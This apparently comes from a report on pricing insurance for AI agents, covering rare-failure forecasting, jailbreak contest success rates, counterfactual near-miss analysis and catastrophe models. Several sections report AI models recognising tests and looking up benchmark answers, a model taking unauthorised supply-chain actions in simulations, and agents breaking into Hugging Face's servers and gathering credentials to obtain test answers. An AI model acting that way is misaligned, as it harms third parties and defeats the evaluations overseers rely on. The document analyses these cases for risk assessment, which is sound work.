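An action that happens once in a million runs will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for warning signs in prompts that seem safe by estimating p, the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful response to each prompt. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, p is 0.0001, and the prompt would almost certainly look safe in a single trial.

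The researchers then apply extreme value theory, which actuaries use for very large losses. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts. To forecast the probability for the riskiest of n prompts, they find the score at which S equals 1/n and convert it back to a probability.

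For example, suppose p is 10⁻⁸ for the prompt that ranks 1 in 100, and 10⁻⁴ for the one that ranks 1 in 1,000. The exponent has halved, and the line implies that it will halve again with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore produce no harmful responses and still predict that a deployment of 100,000 would include a prompt that draws a harmful response one time in ten.

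Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a lognormal distribution.

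An insurer usually cares less about the single riskiest prompt than about the chance of any failure. If prompt i has probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n prompts causes a failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Forecasts of this quantity from 1,000 test prompts were off by a factor of 20 on average. That error is large for setting a price, but smaller than the uncertainty about attack frequency in the email example.

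None of these experiments involved agents doing real work. In the closest one, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many standing instructions. The average error was only 0.05, but choosing an answer is different from taking an action. Measuring p for an agent would also take a lot of agent time. Running each of 1,000 one-hour tasks 100 times would take 100,000 hours.

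### When the test set is missing something

The forecasts assume that deployment brings more prompts of the same kinds as those used in testing. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, and their test and deployment prompts came from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

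A forecast based on a test can be wrong if the test lacks a kind of prompt that appears in deployment. In one experiment, specially optimized attacks make up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the forecast extends a line fitted only to ordinary prompts, which may contain no information about the attacks. A better formula would not solve this, so an insurer has to ask which situations the test left out.

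Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simple navigation task with traps. The training needs safeguards. In one version without them, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Developers could use this method, but an insurer can't retrain a client's model. If a developer had used it, the insurer would need separate tests to check that the model had become safer and had not just learned to score well.

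*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate p with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The method alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses more often. It then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

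Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen prompts, and the predictions were accurate. But they had split 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions at random between the test and deployment sets, so nearly every deployment prompt had another version of the same question in the test set. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which insurers and most clients lack for commercial models. The experiments covered only single questions and answers, so applying the method to agents would take further work.

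### Attackers who adapt

A criminal whose first attempt fails can try again with different words. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one question, rewording raised the probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

Even when a single attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who tries repeatedly may also be likely to succeed at least once. In a contest to break AI agents, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. In the email example, the insurer would therefore need to know how many attempts each attacker makes, as well as how many attacks arrive.

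Skill probably also matters. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. At that rate, anyone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up early, but a test that relied on average participants could still badly understate what a skilled criminal would achieve. The contest covered several kinds of misuse, so its success rate is not a hijacking rate for any particular client.

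### Models that recognize tests

Tests can also mislead if the agent detects that it is being tested. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark, then found the answers online and decoded them.

If an agent recognizes 80% of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and fails 1% of all tests, it fails 5% of the tests it does not recognize. The overall rate can therefore understate the risk in real work. It can also overstate the risk, because an agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may take risks that it would avoid in real work. In its reasoning during a real intrusion, Claude Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated. Because the error can go in either direction, an insurer cannot apply a standard correction for test recognition.

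To check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, evaluators could compare runs in which it writes that it is being tested with runs in which it writes that the situation is real. The course project *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* made this comparison for Claude Opus 4 on a simple coding task. The comparison would miss an agent that recognized a test without writing that it had. An insurer could also ask for tests built from the client's past tasks and copies of its real tools, which the agent should find harder to tell from ordinary work.

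### Results that expire

A test result applies to one version of an agent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, an OpenAI model, took unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in the same tests. An insurer that had relied on results for the older models would have underestimated how often the new one takes such actions. AISI had turned off the filters designed to block these actions, so the difference between the models could be larger or smaller for customers.

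The change can be large even between models from the same company. If a client used Gemini 4 Neon for the first three months of a policy and Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the other nine, the average cheating rate on Gray Swan's test would be about 16%, twice the rate the insurer had used to set the price. Trout and colleagues recommend regular testing during the policy, and Xu and colleagues suggest reassessing the risk when the model is upgraded. The policy would also need to require the client to report changes, including new tools and permissions, which can raise the risk even if the model stays the same.

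Retesting a new version of an agent is practical for common failures. If the old version obeyed 3% of test attacks and the new one obeys 6%, about 750 attacks on each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the same comparison takes about 235,000 attacks on each version.

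## Near misses and how they could have gone worse

Tests can show how often an agent fails, but they give little idea of what a failure would cost in real use. Near misses can help estimate that cost. Claims records contain only the loss that happened, while counterfactual analysis estimates what the same event could have cost under different conditions. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) argues that actuaries treat the past as fixed, although it is only one of the ways events could have gone.

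### Working through one near miss

The analyst picks a past event, lists the conditions that limited the loss, and changes them one at a time, estimating each variant's probability and cost. Suppose a client's coding agent deletes a live database. An engineer notices within minutes and restores the previous night's backup, so the incident costs $5,000. The analyst estimates a 70% chance that someone would notice quickly and a 90% chance that the backup would survive, regardless of how long it took someone to notice.

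| Noticed quickly? | Backup survives? | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes (what happened) | 63% | $5,000 | $3,150 |
| Yes | No | 7% | $200,000 | $14,000 |
| No | Yes | 27% | $40,000 | $10,800 |
| No | No | 3% | $1,000,000 | $30,000 |

The average is about $58,000, nearly 12 times the actual loss, and more than half of it comes from the outcome with a 3% probability. The analyst replaces the $5,000 entry in the claims record with all four outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The weights add up to one, so the record still contains one incident. Counting each outcome as a separate incident would quadruple the frequency.

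Asking how incidents could have gone worse helps most when the record is short. Five such incidents have an 86% chance of including no $1 million loss, so their average cost would probably be far too low. With 100 incidents, the average should be closer to $58,000, and reworking only the cheap ones would make the estimate worse. Replacing the costs of the 63 incidents that cost $5,000 with the $58,000 average would raise the overall average to about $91,000. An analyst should therefore also ask how the costly incidents could have gone better.

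### How the method reached insurers

The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the catastrophe modeling company RMS set out the method in *Reimagining history* (2017). They observed that people often ask how a disaster could have been avoided, but rarely how a mild event could have been worse. In 2004, forecasters at one stage gave Hurricane Ivan a 25% chance of hitting New Orleans as an extreme storm. Ivan turned away, and Hurricane Katrina devastated the city a year later.

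Chance also limited a 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank. Hackers sent payment orders for $951 million, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York paid out only $101 million. A refusal was triggered because one payment was going to a bank on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of an oil tanker on a sanctions list. An insurer that recorded only the stolen amount would miss most of the potential loss.

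Repeated near misses can also help estimate frequency. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, serious loss of foam insulation had occurred on almost 10% of the missions for which images were available. If one serious loss in ten caused fatal damage, the risk was about 1% per mission. Lloyd's points out that nobody had combined these two probabilities, because people seldom analyze near misses that closely.

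For pricing, Lloyd's and RMS recommend building a large catalog of possible conditions, simulating the losses in each period, applying the policy terms and averaging the results. To test how misleading a single history can be, they also simulated many 110-year hurricane records from the same known model. In 95% of these records, the average yearly loss was between 69% and 142% of the true value, and cyber insurers have much shorter records to work from.

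### WannaCry, SolarWinds and two smaller attacks

CyberCube's *Understanding Cyber Tail Risk with Counterfactual Analysis* (2024) considers how two past attacks could have gone worse. The WannaCry ransomware infected about 230,000 computers in May 2017. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and within hours of the outbreak a researcher found a "kill switch" that stopped most new infections. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. Between 10,000 and 20,000 customers may have received the update, but the spies compromised only 115 to 150 companies.

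CyberCube changed one condition at a time and kept the earlier changes in place.

| Attack | Condition added | Companies affected | Companies filing claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | No early warning to Microsoft | 3,300 | 940 |
| | No kill switch | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| | No patch when the attack begins | 7,500 | 3,700 |
| | More sophisticated malware | 33,800 | 16,500 |
| SolarWinds | Attackers seek damage or money | 350 | about 175 |
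| | Wider targeting | over 2,000 | 1,000 |
| | Attack on all affected users | 4,100 | 2,200 |
| | A much larger software supplier | 17,000 | 8,200 |

With the first three changes, the median modeled loss to US cyber insurers was $11.5 billion for WannaCry and $10.0 billion for SolarWinds. Adding the fourth raised these to $34.8 billion and $17.1 billion. Even with only two changes, WannaCry's modeled loss of $4.5–7.4 billion would have exceeded any previous loss in the cyber insurance market. An analyst could check whether such figures are plausible by comparing them with past losses, such as the estimates for 24 major cyber events since 1998 in *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026). Those are economic losses, so the insured part would be smaller.

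CyberCube estimates a return period of about 1,100 years for any single event as large as the worst WannaCry variant. This is not the chance that WannaCry itself would have been that severe, and CyberCube warns against concluding that the world narrowly avoided a 1-in-1,000-year event. CyberCube gives no probabilities for the variants, so an insurer can use them to test whether it could survive such a loss, but can't average their losses to set a price.

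The conditions also affect each other. Attackers who destroy data attract attention sooner than spies do. When CyberCube modeled a version of the SolarWinds attack in which the attackers had different aims, it assumed that faster detection would limit the spread. An analyst who treated the attackers' aim and the time to detection as independent would overstate the worst case.

In *A History of Near Misses*, also from 2024, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and CyberCube modeled how two less famous attacks could have gone worse. In 2021, criminals spread ransomware through software from Kaseya, which IT service companies use to manage their customers' computers. The modeled insured loss was $58 million. It rose to $451 million with a wider infection, $968 million if the ransomware also activated at more of the infected companies, and $3.1 billion if the malware destroyed data instead of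 locking it.

Calculating an average loss from these figures requires probabilities, which Gallagher Re does not supply. If each change has the same chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the probability-weighted average of the median losses is $79 million when that chance is 5%, $174 million when it is 20%, and $650 million when it is 50%. The loss model is the same each time, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from a judgment about probability.

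The other case was a 2022 ransomware attack on the email service of Rackspace, a cloud company. Rackspace moved its customers to a Microsoft service. Without that alternative, the modeled loss rises from $9 million to $56 million. An underwriter could similarly ask whether anyone else can do an AI agent's work if the client has to switch it off.

### How well nuclear precursor estimates have held up

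The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has assigned probabilities to near misses since 1979. A precursor is an event, such as a failed backup generator, that could lead to damage to the reactor core if other things also went wrong. Analysts place the event in an event tree and calculate the conditional probability of core damage. For example, Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, lists a loss of outside power at a Texas plant with a probability of 4 in a million. Adding up these probabilities gives an estimated accident rate:

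core damage frequency = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years

The first study of nuclear accident precursors examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. It estimated 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004). The estimate for 1980–81 was 0.16, about 14 times lower.

The US has had no core damage accident at a commercial power plant since Three Mile Island in 1979. Its reactors ran for very roughly 4,300 reactor-years from 1982 to 2024. At the earlier rate, we would expect about ten accidents in that period, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 20,000. At the 1980–81 rate, we would expect 0.7 accidents, and the chance of none would be about 50%. The record is therefore consistent with the later estimate, but it is weak evidence for it, because a true rate ten times lower would fit the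 record even better.

The older estimate could have been reasonable for its period and still be a poor forecast, because regulators required many changes after Three Mile Island. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, concluded that the first study was useful for ranking events but that nobody should rely on its total as an absolute accident rate. They noted that repairs and new procedures make probabilities from earlier events less relevant. Agents change faster than reactors, so the same problem would arise sooner.

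*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or 0.2 to 0.5 per 1,000. It also finds that engineers' safety analyses had underestimated the frequency of nuclear events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Precursor studies start from real events, but they estimate what would have happened next with the same kind of event tree as those analyses, so their results also call for caution.

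The totals also depend on very few events. Hunter reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the program, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. A short period can look safe simply because it contains no severe precursor. Sattison adds that the NRC changed its models and selection rules so often that its reports can't be used to determine the overall trend.

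Wheatley and colleagues proposed using precursor analysis for cyber incidents, with a quick severity score that leaves out confidential details. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can analyze precursors partly because US law requires nuclear plants to report safety problems and the NRC has inspectors at every plant. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity 'Near Misses'* suggests voluntary reporting to a neutral party, modeled on a system for aviation. An insurer could require clients to report when an AI agent is blocked from deleting data or leaving a restricted environment. Public databases usually omit these blocked attempts.

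### Applying the method to the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a test. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and reached accounts at other companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the events did not affect OpenAI's products or customer data. It describes no ransom demand and no attempt to plant malicious code in the models that Hugging Face's users download.

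The models' narrow aim probably limited the loss. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But some of the credentials the models collected were for databases and cloud services, so an attacker with a different aim might have taken much more.

Detection also helped limit the intrusion. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before OpenAI made contact. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, that alarm would probably have ended the intrusion after about eight days, so detection would have had to fail at both companies for the intrusion to go unnoticed for a month. Those failures might not be independent,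 because the agents also reached credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

The incident could also have gone better. A tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The table below shows how an analyst might combine these conditions. The probabilities and most of the costs are invented. The last cost is close to Gallagher Re's figure for a wider Kaseya infection, which also spread through a supplier to its customers.

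| Outcome | Probability | Insured cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 80% | $2 million | $1.6 million |
| Agents also copy customers' private data | 15% | $20 million | $3.0 million |
| They copy it and nobody notices for a month | 4% | $60 million | $2.4 million |
| They also spread malicious code to customers | 1% | $450 million | $4.5 million |

The average is $11.5 million. If the chance of spread to customers were 0.1%, with the difference added to the top row, the average would be $7.5 million, and if it were 5%, $29 million. The public accounts don't contain enough information to determine which of these is right.

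OpenAI asked two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings in May and June and the alarm on July 19 fall outside that period, so an analyst estimating how earlier or later detection would have changed the outcome has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

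The tree estimates the cost of an intrusion that has already begun, but the insurer also needs to estimate how often intrusions begin. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than 100-fold under the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. An insurer covering customers' agents should therefore not assume that those agents start such intrusions as often as models do in tests.

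### Should a near miss raise or lower the estimate?

Lloyd's and RMS argue that people mistake an absence of loss for an absence of risk, which suggests that an insurer should raise its estimate after a near miss. But in a near miss, something also stopped the loss. CyberCube's *Economy Shows Resilience to Recent Cyber Attacks* (2023) counted more than 100 events with catastrophic potential in six years, nearly all of which cost insurers very little. Insurers may have been lucky, or defenders may be good at containing attacks.

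A near miss is evidence about both how often dangerous events begin and how often defenses fail. Suppose an insurer expects 0.2 serious agent intrusions a year and gives that estimate the same weight as 10 years of data with 2 intrusions. It also expects 1 in 10 intrusions to become a catastrophe and gives that estimate the same weight as data on 10 intrusions, 1 of them catastrophic. It therefore expects 0.02 catastrophes a year. If one intrusion occurs in the next year and the victim contains it, the estimated frequency of intrusions rises to 3/11 a year, the chance that an intrusion becomes a catastrophe falls to 1/11, and the expected number of catastrophes rises by 24%, to about 0.025 a year.

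Suppose instead that the insurer had expected five intrusions a year, based on 50 in 10 years, and saw five, all contained. The estimated frequency stays at five a year, the chance of catastrophe per intrusion falls from 1/10 to 1/15, and the expected number of catastrophes falls by a third. A surprising near miss should therefore usually raise the expected number of catastrophes, while a series of expected near misses should lower it. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion "unprecedented", which is a good reason to treat it as a surprise.

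The insurer should give credit only for defenses that are likely to work again. Two things that helped limit WannaCry may not happen again: a tip-off, which CyberCube thinks probably prompted Microsoft's early patch, and a kill switch in the malware. A company may also fix the weakness after a near miss, which lowers its own risk of a repeat but not the risk at other companies with the same flaw.

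Counting near misses is not enough to estimate the frequency of catastrophes. Suppose none of CyberCube's 100 events had become a catastrophe. The rule of three would then put the chance of catastrophe per event below about 3%. At 17 events a year, that still allows one catastrophe every two years. An insurer would get the same limit from six years with no catastrophe, without counting any near misses. To learn more, analysts have to judge how close each event came to catastrophe, as the NRC does.

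Analysts also have to choose which events to study, and the most dramatic ones may not matter most. At the average cost in the table above, one intrusion like Hugging Face's every ten years among an insurer's clients would add $1.15 million to the insurer's expected yearly loss. Forty database deletions a year like the one in the first example would add $2.3 million, although few of them would make the news. The NRC reduces the bias toward dramatic events by screening every report. In 2024 it screened 165, selected 24 for analysis and found nine precursors, plus a tenth for which the plant had filed no report. An insurer could similarly analyze a random sample of its clients' agent incidents, including those that cost nothing.

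## Catastrophe scenarios

Counterfactual analysis starts from a past event, but some of the losses that worry insurers most have no close precedent, such as a fault that makes thousands of companies' agents delete data on the same morning. For these, insurers use catastrophe models, which were first developed for hurricanes and earthquakes. These models use simulation to turn hypothetical events, exposures and damage assumptions into an exceedance curve.

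### How a catastrophe model works

Modelers build a cyber catastrophe model in six steps:

1. Define the events. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, describe the catalog used by their company, CyberCube. Each event has an attacker, a method, a single point of failure (a technology that many companies depend on) and an effect that insurance might cover.
2. Give each event a yearly frequency.
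3. Find which policyholders the event reaches, usually from the technology they use.
4. Estimate each one's damage. The cost of an outage depends on how long it lasts, and the cost of a theft depends on what the thieves take.
5. Apply the policy terms, such as deductibles, limits and exclusions.
6. Simulate many years. For each year, the computer draws which events happen and adds up the insured losses.

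Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) describes year 2,882 of a 10,000-year simulation, in which companies lost data through a flaw in Windows 7 and ransomware hit the file storage company Dropbox. If a modeler ranks the simulated years from largest to smallest total loss, the loss in the 50th is the 1-in-200-year loss.

The result also depends on whether the modeler looks at whole years or single events. If two events cost $300 million each in the same year, the year's total is $600 million but the largest event is $300 million. Wilkins explains in *Do Actuaries Dream of Cyber Cats?* that insurers use yearly totals to set capital, while reinsurers that cover large single events need a curve for single-event losses. Insurers still disagree about what counts as one cyber event. If a provider released a faulty model to different customers over three weeks, a reinsurer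 and an insurer could easily count the events differently.

### An example with three events

Suppose an insurer's catalog has only three events, and no more than one happens in any year.

| Event | Yearly probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at a software supplier | 5% | $20 million | $1 million |
| Ransomware at a cloud company | 1% | $200 million | $2 million |
| Malware that destroys data worldwide | 0.5% | $600 million | $3 million |

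The average annual loss is $6 million, and half of it comes from the rarest event, whose probability is also the least certain. If the true probability of that event is 1.5% instead of 0.5%, it contributes $9 million and the average doubles to $12 million. Tripling the probability of the supplier outage would raise the average only to $8 million.

The amount of capital the insurer needs could change even more. With the original probabilities, the insurer has a 1.5% chance of losing at least $200 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $600 million, so the 1-in-100-year loss is $200 million. If the chance of the worst event is 1.5%, the 1-in-100-year loss is $600 million.

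Simulating more years reduces random noise but cannot show whether the modeler entered the right probability. In 10,000 simulated years, an event with a 0.5% annual probability will usually occur between 36 and 64 times. A longer simulation would tend to bring the simulated frequency closer to the 0.5% that the modeler entered.

### Stress scenarios

A stress scenario is a single event that an insurer assumes will happen. The scenario gives a loss but no probability, so it can show whether the insurer would survive the event but can't be used to set a price.

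The Bank of England's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has used such scenarios to test insurers. In *Insurance Stress Test 2022 feedback*, Gerken (2023) describes how 17 general insurers and 21 Lloyd's syndicates estimated their losses from three cyber events: a cloud outage, a mass theft of data, and widespread ransomware. After each event, the sector still held more than 120% of its required capital. However, one or two firms fell below 100%, and several could not estimate their losses if key policy exclusions failed, according to the accounting firm PwC. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the participants also disagreed widely about how likely the events were. They had all received the same scenarios, so more detail would probably not have produced agreement on the likelihoods.

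In May 2026 the PRA ran a three-week live exercise that, according to KPMG (2026), combined a cyber disruption with natural catastrophes and a market downturn. Insurance Times reports that insurers did not know the scenarios in advance. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that the 25 insurers kept their required capital but relied heavily on reinsurance and on support from their parent groups. If an insurer passes 80% of a $600 million loss to reinsurers, it pays $120 million, but only if the reinsurers can pay the other $480 million after the same event has hit their other clients.

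The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the data. *Regulator urges cyber insurers to check broker data flows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the PRA wants insurers to examine whether they can get detailed enough exposure data from brokers. Without such data, a modeler can't tell which policyholders an event would affect.

An insurer can add a stress scenario to a probabilistic model by giving it a return period, as Grewal and Cartagena (2023) describe in *Cyber Risk within Capital Models*. With a return period of 100 years, the event happens in about 1% of simulated years. Each time it does, the computer draws the loss from a distribution whose mean is the scenario's loss, with a small spread to allow for uncertainty. Grewal and Cartagena write that choosing the return period is one of the practical challenges, and they recommend involving cybersecurity experts.

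### Lloyd's payment-system scenario

Some published scenarios come with probabilities. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack on a major payment system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years. That figure is an average across three versions of the attack, ranging from $2.2 trillion for the mildest to $16 trillion for the most extreme.

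Lloyd's gives the three versions probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%. Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the results gives an expected loss of $140 billion. The mildest version contributes about half of this, $73 billion (3.32% of $2.2 trillion). Tripling the probability of the most extreme version would raise the total by only about 27%, so this estimate depends much less on the rarest event than the three-event example does.

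Lloyd's is unclear about what period its probabilities cover, however. It describes them as chances over the next five years, but it also calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event. An event with a 3.32% chance over five years has a return period of about 150 years. The glossary also gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. The expected loss is $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years, and $140 billion a year if they cover one.

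Lloyd's presents its scenarios as a way to explore plausible futures, not as predictions. The $3.5 trillion loss is far more than insurers would pay, because cyber premiums worldwide were only about $9 billion in 2022.

### Estimates for the whole cyber market

Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, and CyberCube estimated insured losses for the US market in 2019. They built an artificial set of policies with $2.6 billion in premiums to represent standalone US cyber insurance, and ran it through CyberCube's 23 catastrophe scenarios. The 1-in-100-year loss was $14.6 billion and the 1-in-200-year loss was $16.1 billion, or 5.6 and 6.2 times the premiums. Five scenarios produced about 75% of the average annual loss.

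| Event | Insured loss | Share from business interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Data loss through a common operating system | $23.8 billion | 94% |
| Data loss at a cloud provider | $22.2 billion | 84% |
| Data theft from an email provider | $19.1 billion | 9% |
| Long outage at a cloud provider | $14.3 billion | 92% |
| Ransomware at a cloud provider | $11.5 billion | 49% |

The costliest of the five events was also the least likely, with a return period of more than 300 years. Ransomware at a cloud provider was the cheapest, but it contributed heavily to the average because it was the second most likely. In three of the five events in the table, most of the cost is lost business, so the estimate depends mainly on how long companies stay down. This suggests that downtime is a useful input for modelers of agent incidents to work on.

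Guy Carpenter repeated the exercise for the global market in 2023, using models from three vendors. Coalition's *The Art (and Peril) of Modeling Catastrophic Cyber Risk* reports that the estimated 1-in-200-year loss was between $15.6 billion and $33.4 billion, or 1.1 to 2.4 times the market's $14 billion in premiums.

Relative to premiums, the risk appears to have fallen by more than half since 2019. Higher prices explain part of this. Wilkins notes that cyber rates had more than doubled since 2020, which alone would cut a ratio of 6.2 to about 3.1. The comparison is rough because it sets a US estimate against a global one, but Coalition found a decline for the US alone. It could not tell whether the market or the models had changed.

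Market-wide averages also hide large differences between clients. Wilkins, who works for Gallagher Re, combined three models and found that a 1-in-200-year catastrophe loss would be 83% of premiums for small companies' primary policies (those that pay first) and 532% for large companies' policies. An insurer that applied the market's average ratio could hold far too much capital if its clients were small and far too little if they were large.

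### Why the models disagree

The three vendors' estimates in the 2023 study differed by a factor of two, even though Guy Carpenter had given them the same policies and tried to align their definitions. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates was close to $19 billion for the 1-in-50-year loss, slightly more than for the 1-in-200-year loss. This is surprising, because modelers should agree more easily on less extreme events. Policy limits may partly explain it, since they cap the largest losses in every model.

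Models disagree partly because they use different lists of events. Wilkins finds that vendors define their scenarios so differently that they usually have no direct match. If two models both produce a 1-in-200-year loss of $20 billion, one may get it mostly from cloud outages and the other mostly from ransomware. If an insurer then excluded cloud outages from its policies, its modeled loss would fall sharply in the first model and barely change in the second.

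The models also make different assumptions about which technology each client uses. When a large Amazon data center region fails in a simulation, one model might assign the outage to clients according to Amazon's market share, while another might use external scans of clients' systems. For an insurer with 1,000 clients, a market share of 30% implies 300 affected clients. If the scans find 450, the modeled loss could be 50% higher for the same outage.

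Missing information can also change a model's results. Coalition cites tests by Gallagher Re on five major models, in which leaving out a detail such as a client's name or industry changed some results by −55% to +35%. Coalition sells cyber insurance and promotes its own model, which uses data it collects from policyholders, so it has an interest in pointing out weak inputs, but the test results are still a good reason to check the inputs before arguing about the model.

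When models disagree, insurers often blend them. In Wilkins' method, each of three models simulates 50,000 years, and the analyst sorts each model's simulated years by loss. At each rank, the computer picks the loss from one of the three models at random. This produces a single curve that roughly follows their average. Blending avoids depending on one vendor, but it adds no evidence about which model is right, and an event missing from all three models will also be missing from the blend.

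For the small companies' policies above, the modeled 1-in-200-year losses are 41% of premiums for outages at service providers, 48% for ransomware and 23% for data breaches. These add up to 112%, but the combined 1-in-200-year loss is 83%, because a terrible year for one type of event is usually not a terrible year for the others. Agents could make these bad years coincide more often, since a single hijacked model could leak data at some companies and stop work at others.

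### What a short record can check

No insurer can wait long enough to find out which estimate is right. In the three-event example, the two estimates of the worst event's yearly probability were 0.5% and 1.5%. The chance of ten years without the event is 95% under the lower estimate and 86% under the higher one. An insurer that began by thinking the two equally likely would, after ten years without the event, give the lower estimate only about a 53% chance of being right. It would take about 230 such years for the evidence to favor the lower estimate by ten to one.

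By the rule of three, an insurer would need 600 years without a given event to conclude with 95% confidence that its annual probability is below 0.5%. Doug Fullam of CyberCube told Tech Monitor that cyber data from a decade ago or earlier are often irrelevant, or only slightly relevant, because technology has changed so much. The useful record may therefore never get much longer than ten years.

Estimates of more frequent losses are easier to check. Wilkins' blended curve implies that catastrophes would cost more than 64% of premiums on large companies' primary policies in one year out of ten. If the curve were right, there would be only a 4% chance of going thirty years without such a loss. But vendors make major changes to their models every year, so the model an insurer wanted to check would no longer be in use by then.

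Wilkins thought the models understated the risk of small companies, whose past losses looked worse than the curves implied. In early tests of the mid-2023 versions, the modeled losses for these companies shifted substantially, which Wilkins took as a sign that vendors had responded. A few years of losses can correct the lower part of a curve, but they provide very little information about the part that determines an insurer's capital.

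### AI scenarios so far

By late 2026, insurers and modelers had begun to publish scenarios for AI. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September report by the insurer AXA XL and the consulting firm S-RM. The AXA XL and S-RM report names four scenarios: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach involving AI, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at a critical AI provider. It says each would involve different policies but does not say which would pay.

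In CyberCube's more detailed framework, Laux and colleagues sort AI events into six families, ranging from legal disputes over training data to failures in the AI supply chain. The supply chain family includes a compromised model, a flaw in a widely used connector, and the loss of a model that clients depend on. Laux and colleagues describe a recent precedent for the last of these. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline three days after its June 2026 release, in what they call the first US government shutdown of a consumer AI model, and returned on July 1. Few companies could have come to depend on it in three days, so the insured loss was probably small. A similar withdrawal of an established model could be much more expensive.

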